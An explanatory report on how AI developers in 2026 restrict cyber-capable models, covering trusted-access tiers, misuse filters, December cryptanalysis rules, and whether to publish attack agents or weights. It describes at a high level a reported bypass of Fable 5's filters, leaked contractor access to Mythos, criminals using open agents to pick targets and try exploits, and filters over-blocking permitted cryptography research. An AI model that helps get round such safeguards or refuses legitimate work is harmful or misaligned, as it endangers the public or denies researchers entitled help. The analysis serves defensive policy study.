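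The actual head start was probably about seven months, since Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that matched Mythos 5 at breaking into simulated networks, came out in November 2026. Finding new flaws in source code is a different task, and attackers who rely on open-weight models may still be behind at it.

Months of early access are much more useful to companies that fix their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning service that ran on a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. That is about thirty times the open-source rate, but the customers were many companies with paid staff, and the flaws may have been easier to fix. Mosk's evidence for the value of early access also comes from companies that fix their own code.

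Anthropic says that progress now depends on how fast people can check, report and fix flaws, but at launch it offered up to 25 times as much in model credits as it gave to open-source organisations in cash. In August it added a $35 million credit fund to help open-source developers fix vulnerabilities. Credits can pay for an agent to draft a patch, but not for a volunteer to review it. The calculation suggests that money for maintainers would do more for open-source software than a few extra months of restriction.

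### Large firms before small ones

Nearly all of Glasswing's launch partners were large American companies. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists mostly big banks and security firms, such as Goldman Sachs and CrowdStrike, as the first participants. These organisations already have some of the best security teams in the world.

The developers reply that fixing a flaw in a widely used product protects everyone who installs the fix. If Anthropic can support only fifty partners, choosing the makers of operating systems and browsers will protect far more people than choosing fifty hospitals. This is a good argument where many organisations use the same software, but it doesn't help those that depend on programs few others use. The company in the earlier example, which sold a booking program to 3,000 dental practices, would not have been on any developer's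 list of partners in April.

Both developers have since made access easier for smaller organisations. Anthropic let open-source maintainers apply from the start and now accepts individuals. In August, OpenAI began letting firms such as Accenture and Sophos use its restricted models on behalf of their customers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says the customers do not get direct access to the models. The arrangement helps small companies that have no security team but can afford to hire one of these firms.

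Defenders outside the United States may also be unable to get access to a restricted model, or may lose it suddenly. Daybreak is not available in every region, and Fortune (2026) reports that the US government's June export controls at first barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. A hospital or ministry abroad that builds its defences around such a model therefore depends on the US government as well as on the developer.

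### Who counts as a defender

Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company with access can find flaws and build products that its competitors cannot, so the developer's choice affects who succeeds in the security market. The developer also earns money from the customers it approves.

OpenAI presented its programme as an alternative to this kind of selection. In April the company wrote that it did not think it was "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised objective criteria such as identity checks. Willison (2026) doubted that the two approaches differed much, because OpenAI's best security tools still required a separate application. The later tiers support that doubt. Individuals cannot apply for Daybreak Red, and OpenAI has to judge how much an applicant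 could strengthen security more widely.

Published criteria address part of the objection because applicants can prepare for them without knowing anyone at Anthropic. Anthropic now lists the evidence it accepts for Red Team Access. A penetration-testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either can submit its business registration, public information about its services, proof that two of its testers are certified, and a client reference or similar document.

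But the company still judges its own decisions. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion, and a rejected applicant must wait seven days before reapplying. At OpenAI, support staff cannot overturn a failed identity check or explain why it failed. An outside body that heard appeals would be fairer. Anthropic suggested at Glasswing's launch that an independent organisation might eventually take over large security projects of this kind, but it did not mention appeals.

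### Stolen and misused access

Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report about a handful of people in a private chat group. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that person's access and leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where the model was. Its members had reportedly used the model regularly for two weeks, though not for attacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published the story. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. It had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

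Checking the partners more carefully would not have prevented this, because the group came in through a contractor. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was bound to happen once thousands of people at the partner companies had access. If each of 1,000 authorised people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking access in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak that year would be 63%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but the incident is weak evidence for that, because a contractor's access does not show what a foreign spy service can do.

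The newer programmes address some of these weaknesses. In its two higher tiers, Anthropic limits the number of users and requires background checks and company-controlled devices. In the lowest tier, organisations must replace their access keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From December 15, 2026, that tier will no longer allow long-lived keys.

Identity checks can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Daybreak Blue accounts affected. Even a perfect check cannot predict what a verified person will do later. A dishonest employee with a real passport and a physical key would pass every login check, and only monitoring could catch them. Developers therefore have good reason to insist on keeping records of use, even though some customers dislike it.

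### Whether scarcity is marketing

A model that is too dangerous to sell attracts attention, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". OpenAI had restricted its own GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users about a week earlier. The security expert Bruce Schneier makes a more substantial criticism in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He considers the project a public relations success, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details.

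Some independent evidence supports Anthropic. Willison looked up one of the announced fixes, in the operating system OpenBSD, and confirmed that the surrounding code was about 27 years old (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). He also quotes maintainers of Linux and of the download tool curl, who said that AI-generated bug reports had recently changed from junk to real findings. Because they were talking about AI tools in general, their remarks show that the danger was real but not that Mythos was the best model. AISI's tests are better evidence of Mythos's lead, because Mythos Preview completed a simulated intrusion that no earlier model had. However, those tests measured attacks on networks, while Schneier's claim is about finding flaws.

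Before Anthropic can publish the full details of a flaw it has found, it posts a short fingerprint of them on a public list. Once it releases the details, anyone can recompute the fingerprint to confirm that the company has not changed them. A matching fingerprint does not prove that the flaw was serious. The security company VulnCheck examined the list after five months and found many discrepancies. Anthropic had updated it only twice, in bulk, so the dates on it could mislead. VulnCheck still considers AI tools such as Claude very valuable for finding vulnerabilities.

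Attention and revenue probably influenced how Anthropic presented the model. But creating scarcity was probably not the main purpose of restricting access, because the company accepted applications from individuals within six months and charged about a third of the original price for a stronger version. Competition from OpenAI may partly explain those changes.

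## Deciding what a generally available model will refuse

Trusted-access programmes cover people whose identity a developer has checked. The developer also has to decide what the model will do for everyone else. Refusing more requests gives attackers less help, but it can also deny people help with ordinary security work. Since December 8, 2026, Anthropic has refused to help with research into new attacks on widely used cryptography, even for verified security workers.

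### How refusals, filters and monitoring fit together

Developers use several layers of protection because each one misses things that another may catch. The first is training the model to decline harmful requests, such as requests to write ransomware. The model can use the whole conversation to decide, but it usually has to rely on the user's claims about who they are and what they own.

Misuse filters add a second check. Anthropic's filters are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers during a conversation and block those that look dangerous. Users of Claude Fable 5 got a notice whenever a filter passed their request to a weaker model.

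Monitoring means reviewing an account's past requests. A single request to search a booking program for missing access checks reveals little about the sender. But if one account makes the same request about forty unrelated companies' programs, a reviewer has good reason to ask who is behind it. The developer can then close the account, but by then the model may already have answered.

A filter can block harmless requests or allow harmful ones, and the developer can choose which mistake it makes more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, because a few of them might not be. Anthropic calls this the safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

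Suppose, as an invented example, that a model receives 100,000 security requests, of which 100 are harmful. With a narrow margin, the filter stops 90 of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1,000 harmless ones. With a wide margin, it stops 99 and wrongly blocks 5,000. The wide margin stops nine more harmful requests but blocks 4,000 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if the model can break into a hospital's network, but not if it can only repeat what is in textbooks.

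### Where Anthropic draws the line for security work

In July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories that it had trained Fable 5's filters to recognise.

| Category | Examples | What the filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, removing stolen data, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
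| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, patching, studying logs, taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic prohibits activities that help attackers far more than defenders. The high-risk category is harder to justify to users because it includes penetration testers' daily work. Only the system owner's permission separates that work from a crime, and a filter cannot verify that permission. The verification tiers described earlier exist largely for this reason. Anthropic still forbids some things in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and "any request with stated malicious intent".

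Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities that many widely available models could also find, and to refuse to find those that only it could. This applies the idea of uplift to individual requests. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that found it first would have helped attackers greatly, but scanners now detect it, so finding it again would not help them. The principle is sensible but difficult to apply, since nobody may know how hard a flaw is to find until it is found. It also implies that Anthropic should relax its filters as open-weight models improve.

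The published categories are only a rough guide to what users will experience. In July, Anthropic listed taking malware apart as benign, but by October it was warning ordinary users that its filters might interrupt malware analysis and exploit checking. It still encouraged everyone to review code, patch known problems and look for vulnerabilities in their own source code.

OpenAI also refuses ordinary users nearly all help with building attacks, as the completion rates for its access tiers showed.

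### The cryptanalysis rules of December 8, 2026

In their statement of December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models, both those they use internally and those they sell, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Three days later, Anthropic changed its usage policy and filters. The change covers Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to *Anthropic's new Claude safeguards explained* (Okeke, 2026).

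The policy now forbids using Claude to develop "novel or improved methods to break widely used cryptography", including old schemes that people are supposed to have abandoned. It also forbids developing new ways to solve the mathematical problems that such cryptography relies on. Grubbs (2026), a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, quotes the announcement at length in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*. In the announcement, Anthropic says it does not mean to restrict adding encryption to an app, finding bugs in cryptographic code or developing quantum algorithms for other purposes. Okeke adds that developers can still fix weaknesses such as outdated settings and poor random numbers.

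The rules therefore still let users look for implementation flaws, but not for design flaws in widely used schemes. The table applies the quoted wording to research described earlier, as if a customer wanted to do the same work with Claude today. Anthropic has not ruled on these cases, so the right-hand column is an interpretation.

| Research | Likely status under the new rules |
|---|---|
| Finding coding mistakes in wolfSSL | Allowed |
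| Attacking SpoC, which lost its contest | Allowed, because the scheme is not in wide use |
| Attacking HAWK while it was still a candidate | Unclear, because it was a possible post-quantum replacement that nobody used yet |
| Speeding up the attack on seven-round AES | Unclear, because AES is in wide use but the attack does not break the full cipher |
| Reducing the work needed to factor 1024-bit RSA keys | Forbidden, because old schemes count |
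| Finding a quantum algorithm for structured lattices | Forbidden, because ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on that problem |

The HAWK row is the most troubling. Attacks on candidate schemes do the most good and the least harm, but a cautious reader of the policy might still consider them forbidden, and a cautious filter might block them.

The rules apply to all customers, including those in Anthropic's verification programme. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a general reason for them, saying that AI is improving rapidly at mathematics and cryptography and that "our safeguards need to keep pace" (quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to crack encryption*, 2026).

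There is also a plausible reason to make no exception for verified users. Nobody can give permission to break AES on behalf of everyone who relies on it, whereas a penetration tester can get permission from a network's owner, who would bear most of any damage. If a verified researcher's attack on AES leaked, no patch would repair the damage.

But the companies' own statement of December 5 contains a good argument against a broad ban. It calls testing best practice, because cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". It also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Under the new rules, Anthropic's staff can keep testing standards with Claude, but outside cryptographers cannot.

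Okeke also quotes Eylam Milner, the technology chief of a software security company, who thinks such limits "buy time, not safety" because open models catch up in five to six months. AISI measured a similar lag for hacking. Nobody has published a measurement for cryptanalysis at the level of the December discoveries, so the lag there could be longer or shorter.

### Why 0.006% of sessions can be a large share

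Anthropic estimates that the new safeguards will affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on Opus. The figure is low partly because it is a share of all sessions, including those unrelated to security.

If Opus handles 10 million sessions, Anthropic's estimate allows for up to 600 affected sessions. Suppose 200 cryptanalysts each use Opus for four research sessions, or 800 in total. If all 600 blocked sessions are theirs, the filters have stopped three-quarters of their research sessions. The share of all sessions blocked would still be only 0.006%, because the other 9,999,200 are for tasks such as drafting letters or debugging websites.

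The same 600 sessions could instead belong to people trying to break into banks, in which case the filters would be working as Anthropic intends. The estimate does not distinguish between these possibilities. It also covers only Opus, while a researcher with a hard mathematical problem might well choose Fable or Mythos. If blocked researchers give up on Claude, the percentage will fall, which could be mistaken for an improvement.

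It would be more informative to know what share of cryptography sessions the filters block, and what share of those blocked sessions turn out to be permitted work. Anthropic should soon be able to estimate the first share more easily, because it plans to label such blocks "cryptanalysis". Users can already report mistaken blocks from its coding tool, and McCandlish says the company is working to reduce them.

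### Research that the filters have blocked

Anthropic concedes that the new safeguards may block permitted work, including the design of new cryptography and related research in number theory and computational complexity. Such blocks occurred before December. Fluri and colleagues could not run CryptanalysisBench on GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 in time for their July paper because safeguards blocked the tests. They could test Mythos 5 only through their collaboration with Anthropic researchers.

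The published results would have been misleading without that collaboration, because Mythos 5 did far better than the other models on schemes with no known practical attack. Most schemes in the benchmark never became standards, so letting outsiders run it would have put few real systems at risk.

Liu and colleagues, the Tsinghua group behind the Keccak collision, also complain that false alarms on closed commercial platforms "frequently abort long derivations", and they recommend open-weight models partly to avoid this problem. Interruptions are especially disruptive in this kind of work because it may depend on a long chain of reasoning. However, they do not report how many refusals they met, and they are arguing for open models as public infrastructure. They also used commercial models successfully, so refusals hindered their research but did not prevent it.

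Grubbs reports that models have refused colleagues' ordinary academic requests, sometimes for work the same models would have helped with a few weeks earlier. These reports are anecdotal, but Grubbs was already hearing them before Anthropic announced its new rules, which suggests that at least one developer had tightened its filters without telling users.

Grubbs's more immediate worry is that the restrictions will slow the response to the weaknesses that prompted them. Engineers could use strong models to judge how serious an attack is, find the affected systems and compare possible replacements. The restrictions allow much of this, since engineers can still look for coding mistakes and replace outdated settings. But they prevent a serious comparison of replacements, because testing whether a new scheme is secure means trying to break it.

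Grubbs also expects large companies to negotiate exceptions that small firms and independent researchers cannot get. Grubbs predicts that some American cryptographers will eventually move to Europe and others will join AI companies, where their results will stay secret. Those predictions are speculative, but the July benchmark is an early example of insiders getting access that outsiders lacked.

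Filters can also block work unrelated to security. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how safeguards distorted independent tests of Fable 5. The model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56%.

The effect was smaller on Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, but the pass rate was 17.6% on those that its safeguards redirected to Claude Opus 4.8. The combined rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards redirected about 15% of the tasks. The combined rate describes the performance the public gets, though 22.8% is closer to what Fable 5 can do.

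Developers can reduce the burden on honest users after a launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. That is a large improvement for honest users, but the figure doesn't show whether more harmful questions also got through. Similar improvements may be harder in cryptography, because a legitimate attempt to break a cipher looks just like a malicious one, whereas many biology questions come from patients and students and are easy to recognise as harmless.

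### How well the filters hold

Most published measurements of misuse filters come from the companies that built them. Anthropic tests its models with clear violations of its policy, ambiguous requests and long conversations. Other models grade the answers, and people check the grades.

The best-documented challenge to Fable 5's filters came in June 2026, when Amazon researchers reported a way past them. Within about two weeks, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new filter also raises more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the bypass had given attackers little new ability. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, considers both versions extraordinarily strong.

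The 99% figure applies to one technique that Anthropic already knew about, so it is weak evidence about techniques that nobody has reported. Anthropic writes that it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant. As of June 30, 2026, nobody had found a universal bypass for Fable 5, meaning a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

Even a filter that failed only 1% of the time would be vulnerable to someone who could keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. But 50 blocked requests from one account are easy to notice, so a filter works better when combined with monitoring.

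Anthropic has proposed a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A bypass scores higher if it gives attackers more than they could get from existing tools, works for many kinds of attack, takes little effort to use or is easy to find. Such a scale might have helped in June, when Anthropic and the US government had no agreed standard for judging the bypass in Amazon's report. The government imposed its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of the report, while Anthropic regarded the bypass as minor.

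In the distillation attempt described earlier, Fable's filters worked well enough that Zhipu switched to models with weaker protections, according to Anthropic. The filters' benefit to the public therefore depends partly on how well other developers protect their models.

### Pausing general release until the filters improve

Anthropic took the more drastic step of pausing the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause on November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The aim is to make sure that safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals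 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was mainly meant to improve security and alignment.

The pause does not affect models already on sale, such as Fable 5.2. If Anthropic released a new and stronger model with a narrow safety margin, the model could help attackers, while a very wide margin would block much legitimate work. The pause avoids both problems, but it also keeps the model from people who want it for medicine, teaching or ordinary programming.

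A developer that pauses a release can also keep using the model internally. Albert Castellana, who runs a company that works on post-quantum cryptography, told Okeke that a model too dangerous for the public should not be helping a private company build something even more powerful. Anthropic has taken a small step towards meeting this objection. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Castellana favours a stricter rule, under which a company could not use its newest model to develop the next one until outsiders had been able to use it for some time. That rule would give the company a strong reason to improve weak filters, because holding back a model on their account would also slow its own progress.

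## Deciding whether to publish an agent's code or a model's weights

A company that sells access to a model can later tighten a filter, close an account or stop releasing new models, as Anthropic did in November 2026. Anyone who publishes a model's weights or an agent's code gives up those options, because copies on other people's computers keep working. But publication also lets defenders whom no company would have selected for access use, inspect and improve the tool.

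### What the publisher gives up and what users gain

Identity checks, misuse filters and monitoring work only when requests pass through the developer's computers. A model trained to refuse harmful requests will still refuse them after its weights are published, but anyone who has the weights can train it further until it stops. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (July 2026) reported that underground markets were selling models with their safeguards bypassed. A developer therefore needs to test what the model can do without its refusals before publishing the weights.

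Agent software needs a model to run on, so publishing only the software gives away less. If the software uses a commercial model, the company behind that model can still refuse its requests, but nobody can refuse them if the user runs an open-weight model on their own machine. The risk from published agent software therefore grows as open-weight models improve, even if the software doesn't change.

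An agent's software can make a large difference. Villa and colleagues, who built Chai, gave two ordinary coding agents 30 attempts each to find the two serious flaws in wolfSSL. The one running GPT-5.5 found neither, and the one running Claude Opus 4.8 found the subtler flaw once. Chai, which can run on the same models, reached the two flaws after spending $1.07 and $2.05 on model use, though people still had to confirm them. It also worked with the open-weight model Kimi K2.6.

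Publication helps research and defence. Anyone can read an agent's code to see what it does with private data. Weights are much harder to interpret, but publishing them lets a researcher rerun the same version years later, whereas a company can change or retire a model it hosts. A hospital can search its own programs for flaws without sending them abroad, and no export order can cut off its access.

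Because publication is irreversible, waiting can be valuable. Suppose, as an invented example, that a group thinks its agent has an 80% chance of saving defenders $10 million a year and a 20% chance of costing victims $30 million a year. Publishing now has an expected benefit of $10 million over five years. If a year of testing would settle which outcome to expect, the group could wait and publish only if the agent would help defenders. It would lose the first year's savings, but the expected benefit would rise to $32 million. Waiting loses this advantage if the group learns nothing from the tests, or if somebody else publishes an equally capable agent in the meantime. Somebody else could realistically do so, since open-weight models are about half a year behind the best closed ones.

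### Six releases compared

The most open release so far came from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Seven teams built systems that find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws in the final and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. All seven teams have since published their systems.

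By contrast, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *KryptoPilot*, describe the design of an agent for cryptographic puzzles in detail but link only to a package of mathematical software that it uses. They report that the agent solved 26 of 33 puzzles in six live hacking competitions.

The table compares these two with four releases that earlier sections described. Some papers do not mention a component, which is weaker evidence than a decision to withhold it.

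| Work | Published | Withheld or not mentioned | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (Tsinghua), November 2026 | Early version of the agent software, test problems, example attacks and programs to check them | No deliberate omission stated | Give cryptographers a starting point and let others compare agents |
| Fluri and colleagues, July 2026 | CryptanalysisBench | They built no model of their own, and Mythos 5 stayed restricted | Track progress and test schemes before use |
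| Anthropic, July 2026 | Papers on HAWK and AES, demonstration code for HAWK, a record of the model's reasoning on AES | The model, details of other attacks; agent software not mentioned | Neither attack affects systems in use |
| Villa and colleagues, June 2026 | Chai's method and details of a patched flaw | Identifying details of unfixed flaws; code not mentioned | Stop others from reconstructing unfixed flaws |
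| *KryptoPilot*, January 2026 | The agent's design and its mathematical software | The agent's own code not mentioned | None given |
| DARPA, August 2025 | All seven finalists' systems, with contest problems and records promised | Nothing announced | Give defenders an edge in speed and scale |

Fluri and colleagues weigh misuse most directly. They write that even moderately capable AI could help test new standards, while AI that matched human experts would threaten infrastructure "that cannot be quickly patched". They conclude that people need a benchmark in either case, to know how close AI is to matching experts. Anthropic asks how researchers should respond if a model breaks a scheme that people rely on, and leaves the answer to a wider discussion.

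Villa and colleagues handle individual flaws carefully but do not discuss what an attacker could do with their method. DARPA mentions that adversaries already use AI and treats this as a reason to equip defenders, but does not consider that adversaries might use the published systems. Neither the KryptoPilot paper nor the Tsinghua paper has a passage on misuse.

### The argument for an "Open Oracle"

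The Tsinghua group bases its case for openness on Kerckhoffs's principle, which Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in an 1883 essay on military cryptography. It holds that a cipher must stay safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Armies lose equipment and people change sides, so the enemy will eventually learn the design. Replacing it can take years, compared with minutes for changing a key.

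Modern cryptographers publish their designs so that outsiders can look for weaknesses before anyone depends on them. NIST chose AES this way, through a public contest. Liu and colleagues want to make the tools that test ciphers public too. They call their proposal an Open Oracle, after the imaginary helper that answers questions instantly in cryptographers' security proofs. It would consist of open agent software running on open-weight models, which anyone could use and audit.

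Liu and colleagues argue that the few expert cryptanalysts have mostly concentrated on a handful of famous standards, leaving many ciphers for small devices and many post-quantum candidates poorly studied. Agents could examine all of them. Designing and standardising a new cipher also takes five to ten years, while an automated attack spreads as fast as people can find computers to run it. Liu and colleagues therefore think that designers and public evaluators need equal analytical power before a scheme goes into use. They also object to leaving judgements about everyone's security to institutions whose tools nobody else can examine.

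These are serious reasons, but Kerckhoffs's principle does not justify extending the case for public designs to public attack tools. The principle is about what designers should assume about the enemy. Applied to agents, it means designers should assume that the enemy has the best agent in existence. That assumption is sensible whether or not anyone publishes such an agent, and it is not a reason to publish one.

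Publishing the design of the AES cipher is safe because each user still has a secret key. An attack agent has no equivalent of that key, so anyone with a copy and enough computing power can use all of its abilities.

The argument therefore has to rest on the benefits of equal access, which depend on the target. For a scheme that is still a candidate, as HAWK was, equal access helps the designers and endangers almost nobody. For a scheme already in wide use, it favours attackers, who can act before users have migrated to another scheme. Liu and colleagues mostly write about testing schemes before deployment, and their case there is good, but the same software can attack schemes already in use.

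The group's reproducibility argument for publishing is strongest for failed searches, which it discusses least. Others can check a working attack without the tool that found it, and the group acknowledges that its results "hold independently of specific model weights or orchestration harnesses". But if a company announces that its best model spent a month on a cryptographic standard and found nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether the standard is strong or the search was poor. With an open tool, they could repeat the search and vary it.

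The group also hopes for a cycle in which verified successes and failures from each search help train stronger open-weight models. These models would help every attacker as well as every designer who tests a cipher, and nobody could withdraw them once their weights were published.

### What withholding would prevent

The three main reasons to withhold code or weights are that published tools help less skilled attackers, that nobody can take them back, and that some of their targets cannot be patched. The first and third reasons apply to different kinds of agent.

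Agents that break into networks are the main concern when it comes to helping less skilled attackers. Many criminals want to do this but lack the training, and a ready-made agent saves them from having to build one. As explained earlier, a cryptanalysis agent would help a novice much less.

Targets that cannot be patched are the greater concern in cryptanalysis, but states are the attackers best placed to exploit them, and they have specialists who could build their own agent. The Tsinghua paper describes its method in enough detail that a skilled team could probably rebuild the software, and it says the method works with any agent software. Withholding the code would therefore have slowed a state very little.

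The published version is also weaker than the one that produced the results. Liu and colleagues call it an early preview and expect modest performance without adjustment. In the original work, a researcher restarted the stalled Keccak search and server clusters finished it, but the release provides neither that expertise nor that computing power. The release probably adds little risk for now, but that could change quickly because users can connect a stronger model as soon as one becomes available.

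The most important factor in deciding whether to publish a model's weights is how its hacking ability compares with that of existing open-weight models. The first open-weight model to reach a new level of hacking ability lets attackers privately run a more capable model than they could before, but a second model of the same strength adds much less. A developer slightly behind the leading open-weight models can reasonably publish with fewer precautions than one ahead of them.

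### Metasploit and other published attack tools

Security workers have argued about whether to publish attack tools since long before AI agents existed. In 2003, H. D. Moore released Metasploit, a free collection of exploits that users can run through a single interface. Penetration testers use it to show clients that an unpatched machine is open to attack, and teachers use it to train testers. Criminals and spies have also used it. The security company Rapid7 bought the project in 2009, and the core software is still free.

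Metasploit fits both sides' predictions. It let people use exploits they lacked the skill to write, as critics had feared. Defenders also came to use it routinely, and because it is open, makers of security products can study it to learn how to detect it. Nobody has a reliable count of the break-ins it enabled or prevented, so its long life does not prove that it did more good than harm.

In 2011, Benjamin Delpy released Mimikatz, a tool that extracts passwords from the memory of Windows computers. The release put pressure on Microsoft, which later made Windows store passwords more safely. But many organisations were slow to change, and the destructive NotPetya attack of 2017 used code based on Mimikatz to spread through company networks.

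The record of withheld tools is mixed too. Fortra sells Cobalt Strike, a product that imitates an intruder inside a network, only to customers it has vetted, but criminals have used stolen copies for years. Controlling sales still had some value, because it helped Fortra and Microsoft obtain a US court order in 2023 to disrupt servers running illegal copies. The maker of a free tool would have had much weaker grounds for such a case.

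These precedents suggest that defenders can cope with published attack tools when they can patch the flaws involved, but they are a weaker guide to agents. Most of Metasploit's exploits target known flaws, so each one becomes less useful as users install the patch. An agent can look for new flaws, and it becomes more useful whenever its owner connects a better model. The precedents also offer no close parallel for a tool that could break a widely used cipher.

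### Criminal use of open AI agents

Attackers have already used open agent software, but little evidence has been published. In the best-documented case, reported by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, a Chinese-speaking attacker combined the open-source agent framework Hermes Agent with a DeepSeek model. In a session on May 7, 2026, the agent chose which products to target, collected exploits others had published and tried them. Unit 42 recovered no further instructions from the attacker for these steps.

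None of the agent's attempts succeeded, because the systems it found were not set up in the way the exploits required. The attacker had more success working by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 says that the agent did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes. The agent also started a file server that exposed the attacker's tools, target lists and access keys to the internet.

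This case illustrates the limits of safeguards. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its systems had refused requests that broke its rules and had disabled an account it believed belonged to the attacker. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably pushed the attacker towards a more permissive model. Open agent software makes switching models easy. But the attacker used DeepSeek's own online service, not downloaded weights, so DeepSeek could in principle have monitored the requests. The case is therefore much stronger evidence about open software and lax supervision than about open weights.

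Another open-source attack platform, CyberStrikeAI, may have contributed to more serious harm. CSO Online's *AI-powered attack kits go open source* (2026) reported in March that the platform was linked to the attacker who broke into hundreds of Fortinet firewalls. That link does not establish how much the platform contributed to the break-ins. The security company Hadrian writes that researchers saw at least 21 internet addresses running CyberStrikeAI over five weeks in January and February 2026. Some could have belonged to people testing it for defence.

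Download counts are even harder to interpret. TechRadar's *A mysterious Chinese AI pentesting tool has appeared online* reported more than 10,000 downloads of a tool called Villager, but these could have come from students, testers, automated copying or criminals. *Cybercriminals Are Leveraging Autonomous AI Offensive Security Agents* (Paganini, 2026) relays a warning from the security company Resecurity that attackers could turn agents built for authorised testing against real systems with very little modification. The warning is plausible, but Resecurity sells protection against such attacks. The same report also says these tools make security testing cheaper.

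Criminals can also get AI hacking tools elsewhere. AhnLab's *Spread and Evolution of AI-Based Hacking Tools* describes a market that has grown since June 2023 and now includes paid services and free open-source tools. If a university keeps its agent private, criminals can still use these tools, but they may be denied a better one.

### Choices between open and closed

A group can publish only part of its work. Fluri and colleagues, for instance, released a benchmark without an agent. This lets outsiders measure any model they can use, with little direct risk to real systems. The main risk is that a developer could use the benchmark's automatic marking to train a model to attack ciphers. The group could limit this by keeping some tasks private, which would also show whether a model had merely memorised the public ones.

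Anthropic publishes results without releasing the agent. Readers can check the HAWK result by running the demonstration code, but they cannot rerun the search to learn how often it fails, how much human help it needs or whether $100,000 is a typical cost.

Publishing a detailed result can also give attackers some of the help that withholding the agent was meant to prevent. The KryptoPilot researchers tested ChatGPT on nine difficult puzzles, each based on a published attack, and gave it either no paper, the abstract or the full text. It reasoned correctly on two puzzles without the paper, four with the abstract and all nine with the full text. Its code was still often wrong, and puzzles built around a particular paper are easier than real targets. But a full account of a practical attack on a scheme in use could help an ordinary model a great deal.

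Delaying release gives maintainers time to fix flaws before attackers can use the released system to find them. DARPA announced before the final that the finalists' systems would become open source after the contest. The first four came out on August 8, 2025, the day it named the winners, while it was still reporting 18 real flaws from the final to the maintainers of the affected programs. Those programs were public, so an attacker could have run the new systems on them and perhaps found some of the same flaws before a fix was ready. Waiting a few more weeks would have reduced that risk with little harm to anyone.

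Delaying release is most useful when maintainers can use the time to fix a known list of flaws. It does less to reduce the risk from an agent's general ability, since the agent can find other flaws once it is released. The publisher can make better use of the delay by letting defenders run the agent first.

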